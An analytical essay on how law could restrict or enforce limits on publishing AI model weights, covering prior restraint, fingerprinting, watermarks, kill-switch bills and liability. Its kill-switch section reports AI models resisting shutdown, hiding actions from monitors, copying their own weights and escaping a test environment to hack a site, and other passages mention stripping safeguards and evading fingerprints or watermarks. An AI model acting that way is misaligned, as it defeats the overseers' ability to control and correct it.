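A law can punish people after they publish or stop them beforehand. American courts call the second kind a prior restraint, and presume it unconstitutional when it applies to speech. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government did get its order in the *Progressive* case, which is a rare exception.

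Punishing someone after they publish weights accomplishes little, because other people will already have copies. A useful rule has to apply before publication, which is when courts are most suspicious of restrictions. The government's best argument is that the damage would be irreparable, since nobody can recall the weights. It would have more trouble showing that the damage was direct and immediate, because someone would first have to download the model, strip its safeguards and use it in an attack, and usually only a test would show that the attack could succeed.

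A licensing scheme is more likely to be upheld than an order against one publisher. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that approves films before cinemas can show them must decide within a short fixed time. To forbid a film, the board must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. In other cases the Court struck down permit systems that gave officials no clear standard, because an official with unlimited discretion can punish views he dislikes. It has been more lenient when permits do not depend on content. It allowed Chicago to require permits for large events in its parks without the full *Freedman* procedure, although officials still needed adequate standards and courts had to be able to review their decisions.

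*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is good advice because the safeguards would burden an agency relatively little, and without them, a court that found weights to be speech might strike down the scheme just when the agency needed it. The safeguards would also protect developers from arbitrary decisions even if weights turned out not to be speech.

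The forbidden ability and the score that counts as having it would already be public. The agency might then have 30 days to test the hospital model and either approve its release or ask a judge to forbid it. The judge might have another 30 days to decide, and could hear evidence about the hacking tasks in private. The developer would wait at most 60 days. That delay matters when open models are only four to six months behind closed ones, but it would be tolerable if few models need a licence. The agency would bear the burden of proving that the model was dangerous.

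If a film board misses its deadline, the cinema can show the film. If the same default applied to weights, one slow official could cause a release that nobody could undo. The statute could let the agency ask the judge for a single short extension by giving reasons, and treat silence as approval only after that.

Current American practice falls well short of this, as the June order against Anthropic showed. Axios reports that the August framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Vague terms do less harm in a voluntary scheme for hosted models than they would in a compulsory licence to publish, which would need much clearer ones.

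The government might still win if a court applied strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was near. The government could argue that a model able to help with biological weapons is far more dangerous than a course on negotiation. But the Court stressed that the law covered only help given in coordination with those organisations. A developer that publishes weights openly isn't coordinating with anyone, which weakens the government's argument from *Holder*.

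### Free expression law in Europe

Apertus is a Swiss model, and Switzerland is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security and preventing crime. A European judge would therefore spend less time than an American one deciding whether weights are speech. The judge could assume that they are and ask whether the restriction was proportionate.

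The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints with great care but doesn't presume them unlawful. Its best-known decision on them concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. British courts had barred the *Observer* and the *Guardian* from printing his allegations. In 1991 the Court held that the ban had been justified until the book came out in the United States in July 1987. After that, the ban no longer protected a secret, because anyone could obtain the book. By the same reasoning, a European government might lawfully delay the release of an open model with a new and dangerous ability, but would have to lift the restriction once a company abroad had published an equivalent. The Court has not applied this reasoning to weights.

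China regulates content directly. According to Paradis, its rules in 2024 forbade AI outputs that damaged the national image or undermined social stability, and required systems to follow "socialist core values". American courts would almost certainly strike down such a law, because it restricts models based on the opinions in their outputs.

### How the wording of a rule changes the result

Rules that address the same worry about break-ins can have very different chances of surviving a challenge in an American court. The table compares three such rules with a rule about political persuasion.

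| Rule against publishing | What it targets | Likely review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that contain information about breaking into networks | Content | Probably strict scrutiny | Textbooks contain the same information |
| Weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The file, by how it was made | Intermediate scrutiny at most | Covers many harmless models |
| Weights of a model that can break into a test network after fine-tuning | Function | Intermediate scrutiny at most | Depends on a good test |
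| Weights of a model that is unusually good at changing voters' minds | The effect of speech on its audience | Probably strict scrutiny | Political persuasion is at the centre of free speech |

The function rule resembles the law in *Corley*, which applied to programs that could unlock a disc. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein make this argument in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which defends SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill. The bill would have required developers either to certify that they had reasonably ruled out certain extreme abilities or to take precautions against their misuse. A developer that published weights probably couldn't take those precautions, so the bill would have stopped some open releases. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein think it would have survived a First Amendment challenge because it restricted weights for what they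 enable people to do. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry season, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

Paradis would object that a law on the design or spread of language models burdens speech whatever its purpose. He compares such a law to one on the colours in a picture. But he accepts that governments can regulate hazardous uses and abilities more directly, and suggests they aim at the algorithms or the whole AI system. Governments can often do this when a model is hosted. Once a developer has published the weights, however, there may be no system under anyone's control, so a rule on hazardous abilities must either cover the weights or leave open models unregulated.

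Function is easiest to distinguish from content when the model acts by itself. Breaking into a network would be a crime if a person did it, and a rule covering models that can do this needn't mention any text. The distinction is less clear if the feared ability is telling a novice how to make a pathogen. The model's function is then to convey information, and a judge may treat a capability rule as a content rule. The drafter can reduce this risk by basing the rule on what people accomplish with the model instead of on its answers, for example with an uplift trial that measures how much the model helps novices with a harmless laboratory task.

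A restriction is even harder for the government to defend when the weights store text. If the 70-billion-parameter model can recite a weapons manual, publishing its weights also publishes the manual, which makes the weights look more like speech than they would if the model only had a skill. The Munich court's view that weights can contain a work would help a prosecutor show that the manual is in the file, but it would also help the developer claim free speech protection.

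Whichever rule the legislature chooses, it should leave developers other ways to communicate. The developer of the hospital model could still publish its research paper, its source code and a version without the dangerous ability, and could offer the full model to vetted users. Leaving these options open makes it easier to argue under intermediate scrutiny that the law restricts no more expression than necessary.

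Marginal risk also matters in court. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, banning the publication of another does little for the interest the government says it is protecting, and a judge may strike down the ban for that reason. For each refusal, the agency should therefore record which open models it used for comparison and how much risk publication would have added. It should also reopen the decision when a model like K3 appears.

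## Enforcing each kind of rule

Suppose the judge sides with the agency, so the developer may not publish the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model. The ban works only if officials can detect a violation, prove it in court and issue an order that still makes a difference. How hard these steps are depends on how the legislature worded the ban.

An artifact rule might forbid holding or sharing the weights file without a permit. An information rule might forbid disclosing a particular weapons manual, which the model can recite, to people without clearance. A capability rule might forbid supplying a model that can guide a novice through a break-in at a hospital, or offering access to one without safeguards against that use. These rules fare very differently when someone steals or publishes the file, fine-tunes or distils the model, or uses the hosted model from abroad.

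### Theft of the file

Copying the 140 GB file over a one-gigabit connection takes about 19 minutes, and only the developer can see it happen, so all three rules depend on the developer's own security. A limit on outgoing data, like the one in the January 2025 export rule, helps a good deal. Servers limited to sending 1 GB an hour can still deliver about 170,000 replies of 1,000 words each in that hour, but a thief would need nearly six days to copy the file. That gives security staff time to notice, though the limit doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

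The best-known scale for such defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 most operations by the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues thought that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need government help. A statute can require a level, and inspectors can check that two people approve each access to the weights or that the drives are encrypted. But the levels are targets, and nobody has measured how often a company at level 3 stops criminal gangs.

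If the police find a suspicious file, they can compare its hash, a short code that software calculates from a file, with the original's. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one, so a match is excellent evidence of copying. But the weights file has about 1.1 trillion bits, and a thief can alter one without any noticeable effect on the model, so a mismatch is very little evidence that the file wasn't copied.

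Under the artifact rule, a match largely settles the case, and a court can order the thief to hand over every copy. Under the information rule, prosecutors must also run an extraction test to show that the file contains the manual, and a thief who has never started the model can argue that nobody has learned anything. The capability rule, as worded above, doesn't apply until the thief supplies the model to someone. A drafter who prefers a capability rule should add a duty to secure any model with the listed ability and make it an offence to steal one.

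A developer may also be able to make a stolen file useless by encrypting it and releasing the key only to approved chips. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a scheme from the company OPAQUE. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so it's too early for a statute to rely on the scheme.

### Public release

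If the thief or the developer posts the weights on a public site, officials will probably hear about it the same day, but that may be too late. If everyone who has the file sends it to one more person in each round over a one-gigabit link, nine rounds turn one copy into 512 in under three hours.

Officials can order the site to take the file down, and the site can use the hash to block unchanged re-uploads, but neither step removes the copies people already have. Artifact rules typically fail this way because the order comes after the copies have spread, even though the violation is easy to prove.

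The information rule has the same problem. To justify the takedown, officials also have to confirm that the manual is in the file, which tells everyone with a copy what to look for.

The capability rule requires a test result, which can take weeks to get unless the agency tested the model before release. Once the agency has a result, it can order companies that offer the published model as a service to add safeguards, regardless of who posted the file. The artifact rule also covers those companies, but it makes every student who kept a copy an offender too.

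### Fine-tuning by a stranger

If someone using a pseudonym downloads the model, trains away its refusals, compresses it to 35 GB and posts it under a new name, its hash will no longer match the original's. The new model's description may not name the original either. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, don't document any parent.

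Researchers have therefore developed fingerprints, which identify a model's ancestry from features that survive modification. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, but only slightly. Cosine similarity treats each model's weights as a direction in a space with billions of dimensions. It is 1 if two models' weights point the same way and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool combines several such comparisons and samples the same positions in every model of the same shape. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads only 100 to 300 MB and takes about two minutes. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

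The fingerprinting tool named the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. That is good enough for officials to confirm a suspicion about a particular model, but they should not use the tool to generate a list of offenders. With only 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could be as high as about 2.8 percent. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, so searching all of them for descendants of one model would produce about 80,000 false matches at that rate, and nearly 3,000 even at 0.1 percent.

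Methods for detecting whether two models are related vary widely in accuracy. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six of them on 56 models from seven families. Two methods that compare weights never matched unrelated models, but they missed 6 to 8 percent of the related pairs. Three that compare models' internal responses to test sentences found every related pair, but at the usual cut-off they also matched 71 to 100 percent of the unrelated pairs, probably because models trained on similar text process it in similar ways. Tang and colleagues' own method tracks how a model's internal representation of a sentence changes from layer to layer, and it sorted all 770 pairs correctly.

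Heavy retraining defeats some of these methods. Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained on another 500 billion tokens, and one of the weight-based methods gave the two models a similarity of only 0.02. An attacker can also reorder a model's internal units without changing its answers, and in one test this cut the other weight-based method's score to 0.09. Tang and colleagues' method scored above 0.99 in both cases. Attackers haven't had years to study it, though, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that published attacks have beaten fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

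*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's family by how the model refuses requests. In one test, this method matched all 76 modified models to the correct family out of six. Before relying on it, a regulator should see results for models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, since those matter most for enforcement.

A court also needs to know how to interpret a similarity score. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a similarity of 0.927 between a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's, and Huawei denied copying. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Bin Adil and Aamir describe their own tool's output as "statistical consistency, not proof". A prosecutor should present such a score with the range for unrelated models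 and the error rate, as with other expert evidence.

A good fingerprint lets the artifact rule cover the stranger's version, provided the statute defines weights to include modified ones. The information rule requires a new extraction test, since fine-tuning can make stored text easier or harder to retrieve. The capability rule would normally require a new capability test, but a fingerprint can reduce that work if the legislature presumes that any descendant of a model with the listed ability also has it, and lets the supplier prove otherwise. None of these methods identifies the stranger, so in practice the order goes to the hosting site.

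### Distillation into a smaller model

Suppose instead that a company collects the hosted model's answers and trains an 8-billion-parameter student model on them. No file has moved, so the artifact rule doesn't apply. Bin Adil and Aamir stress that comparing the two models' weights can't reveal the link, because the student inherits none of the hosted model's weights.

Some fingerprints use outputs instead of weights, but they can mislead an investigator. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the tokens that different models consider likely. Five of the models it tested came from DeepSeek, which had trained existing smaller models on answers from its R1 model. For all five, the fingerprint ranked the smaller model that DeepSeek had started from among its top two candidates, so it identified that model rather than R1. The margins can also be small. Models compressed to four bits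 per weight had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.85 with their own originals, while the most similar pair of different models reached 0.81.

A watermark gives the provider a better chance of detecting text its model generated. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes using each token to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens for the next position, and making the green ones slightly more likely. Readers won't notice, but anyone who knows how the software makes the split can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7. The chance of finding 140 or more in such text is below one in ten million.

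A student model can inherit traces of its teacher's watermark. Sander and colleagues, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), detected such traces with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. Whoever trains the student can weaken these traces by paraphrasing the teacher's answers before training. Watermarking doesn't protect an open-weight model, because anyone running it can skip the step that adds the watermark.

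Under the information rule, officials would have to show that the student recites the manual, and it probably won't if the distiller asked only about programming. The capability rule fits much better, because officials can test the student like any other model and needn't prove where its skill came from. The main weakness of capability rules is that officials have to know the student exists and get access to it. If a criminal group keeps it on a private computer, nobody may find it until after an attack.

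### Hosted use from abroad

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number and visit the building where its buyer promised to keep it. But a user of a hosted model registers with an email address and can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN). An American user can also forward the model's answers to anyone.

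This is a good argument against sorting users by nationality, but it doesn't show that hosted models are hard to control. The provider can refuse a given kind of help to all users, or switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

The artifact rule doesn't cover this event, because the file stays on its server. Under the information rule, officials can use the provider's logs to prove that a reply contained the manual, but someone has to find that reply among billions. Officials can enforce the capability rule without watching users, by opening accounts through a foreign connection, making 1,000 attempts to get help with a break-in and counting how many succeed. If 30 succeed and the limit is five, they can order better safeguards from the provider and then repeat the test.

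The table sets out the work for each event and rule.

| Event | Rule | What officials must detect | What they must prove | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Artifact | An unusual transfer or a missing drive | The copy matches the original | Return or deletion of every copy |
| Theft | Information | The same | The file contains the manual | Return of the file and silence about its contents |
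| Theft | Capability | The same | The model has the ability, and the statute covers taking it | Return of the file and better security |
| Public release | Artifact | A download page | The hash matches | Takedown |
| Public release | Information | A download page | An extraction test recovers the manual | Takedown, which draws attention to the manual |
| Public release | Capability | A download page | The model passes the hacking test | Takedown, and safeguards at companies that host the model |
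| Fine-tuning | Artifact | An upload with related weights | A fingerprint shows descent | Takedown, if the definition covers modified weights |
| Fine-tuning | Information | An upload that recites the manual | A new extraction test recovers it | Takedown |
| Fine-tuning | Capability | An upload without safeguards | A new test result, or descent from a listed model | Takedown, and safeguards at hosts |
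| Distillation | Artifact | Nothing | No copy exists | Nothing |
| Distillation | Information | A student that recites the manual | An extraction test recovers it | Withdrawal of the student |
| Distillation | Capability | A student with the ability | The student passes the hacking test | Withdrawal or safeguards |
| Hosted use from abroad | Artifact | Nothing | No transfer took place | Nothing |
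| Hosted use from abroad | Information | A reply containing the manual | The logs show the reply and who received it | A block on the topic, or closing the account |
| Hosted use from abroad | Capability | Safeguards that fail in tests | The failure rate exceeds the limit | Better safeguards or a shutdown |

### Where officials can act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Other kinds of rule also depend on chokepoints. Before release, the developer is the obvious one, and a single order to that company can cover every copy. After release, people still need a place to download the model and hardware to run it on.

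Hosting sites are the most practical place to enforce rules on modified models. A site could compare every new upload with the fingerprints of a short list of restricted models, and have a person review each match before removing anything. An article in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home. Checking uploads avoids much of that objection, because downloaders could stay anonymous and the check would apply equally to Americans and foreigners. People could still share restricted models privately or through sites in other countries.

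Cloud companies know who is paying for their chips, but usually not what the customer is running. At $3 an hour for each H100 chip, someone can run the 70-billion-parameter model on two chips for $6 an hour, or compress it to fit on one for $3. That customer looks like thousands of others, so the cloud company would have to search its customers' files to find the model, which hospitals and law firms would rightly resist.

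Rules are easier to enforce against companies that openly sell access to a restricted model. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, observes that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a Chinese strategy of giving weights away and selling the services around them. Developers who rely on that income have something to lose if they ignore a regulator, and so do the American companies that host their models.

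Restricting chip supply is the bluntest form of control. According to the American Action Forum, the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to keep chipmaking equipment from China. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China still lawfully buys large volumes of advanced chips and gets around the controls through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise calls remote access to chips "a path of least resistance" for restricted organisations. Even perfect chip controls would affect the training of models far more than their use. Training Apertus took 4,096 chips, but two are enough to run it.

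### Orders to delete or shut down a model

A court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and punish anyone who disobeys it. Injunctions work well against a developer or a known thief, but they don't help against people nobody can identify.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos after people closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete the photos and the algorithms it had developed with them. In 2023 the drugstore chain Rite Aid agreed to similar terms over a system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It also had to tell other companies to delete what they had built from the images.

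These orders don't require anyone to locate the offending data inside the model, which is an advantage over orders to remove particular content, such as the Munich court's order on song lyrics. But the FTC acted because of how the companies had treated people, not because of what the models could do. If the developer of the hacking model obtained its data lawfully and told customers the truth about the model's safety, the FTC may have no case. Officials also can't easily verify a deletion, because a company can wipe its servers and sign a sworn statement while one employee still has the file on a drive.

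Deletion also destroys evidence. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to suspend or shut down a model after a serious incident, but the company would have to preserve the weights and its records. Investigators could then repeat the tests, and the company could restart the service if the order was a mistake. A statute that requires deletion should first let a court or agency secure a sealed copy.

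The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July. The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar channel and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The model must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. At $3 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about $13 million of computing power, so the bill would exempt it unless the Secretary changed the definition, which the bill allows.

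A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. No response within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day, nearly 15 times the average daily revenue of a company just above the revenue threshold.

Most incidents that would justify an order involve a model's dispositions, such as resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage would also count. It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital, because the developer didn't intend that but the model did what its user asked.

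CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to a 1993 encryption chip that had built-in government access and in which researchers soon found a serious flaw. The comparison is weak for hosted models, because providers can already switch them off, and the bill would let officials order a shutdown but not carry one out themselves. The article is more persuasive when it warns that foreign customers may avoid American models that officials can shut down. It also objects that the bill exempts incidents during structured testing, which would exclude the events that prompted it.

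The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) describes one of those events, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, hacked Hugging Face and roamed the internet for four days. The exemption may not cover this, because the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. The sponsors should make clear that the exemption ends when a model escapes the test environment.

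A shutdown order does little once copies of the weights exist elsewhere. The bill counts a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, but if the model has already sent them to another computer, switching off the original service won't stop the copy.

### Paying for the harm afterwards

Liability doesn't require officials to detect anything, because the injured person brings the case. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the injured person can't prove carelessness. Software counts as a product under the directive, including AI systems that run in the cloud, but information does not. The preamble gives the content of e-books and bare source code as examples of information.

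Weights don't fit neatly into either category. A hosted model is almost certainly software. A bare weights file contains no instructions, so its publisher could argue that it is only information. A court might reply that the file has no use except as part of a working program. A company that builds the weights into a product would struggle to argue that the whole product is only information.

The same doubt arises when someone is harmed by following a model's answer. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's highest court considered a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the physical newspaper. The provider of a chatbot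 that gave similar advice would cite that case. The injured user could reply that the software itself was defective because it was prone to produce dangerous advice.

Suppose criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient suffers harm. The hospital can't claim its own losses under the directive, which compensates only individuals. The patient could sue the developer, and a liable developer wouldn't owe less just because criminals contributed to the harm. But the patient would have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this contributed to the attack. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove.

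Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer. That would make the stranger who removed the safeguards liable, but a claimant would have to find them first. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so a university that published the weights would probably not be liable. A developer that published them to attract paying customers would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

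### Which failures better drafting can mend

An artifact rule that covers only exact copies stops applying as soon as someone changes one bit. The legislature can easily fix this by including modified and compressed versions in the definition and letting prosecutors use a fingerprint to prove that one model derives from another, provided an independent laboratory has measured the method's error rate. A broader definition cannot recover 512 copies that have already been distributed, or make distillation a file transfer, since distillation trains a new model on the original's outputs. For these problems, the legislature can only impose earlier duties, such as secure storage and testing before release.

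The information rule's problems of proof can be partly fixed. A judge can hear evidence about the manual in private, and officials can put the manual on a long list of restricted documents without saying which ones a particular model contains. But if the hazard is a skill rather than a text, the drafter would have to define the rule by what people can do with the model, which would make it a capability rule.

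Better drafting helps capability rules most, because many of their difficulties come from having to gather evidence after the event. A statute can require testing in advance, presume that a listed model's descendants share its ability, give testers access to the weights, and make hosting companies responsible for safeguards. But a statute can't help officials test a model they don't know exists. The hospital's best protection against a student model on a criminal's own computer is to patch its software before the attack.
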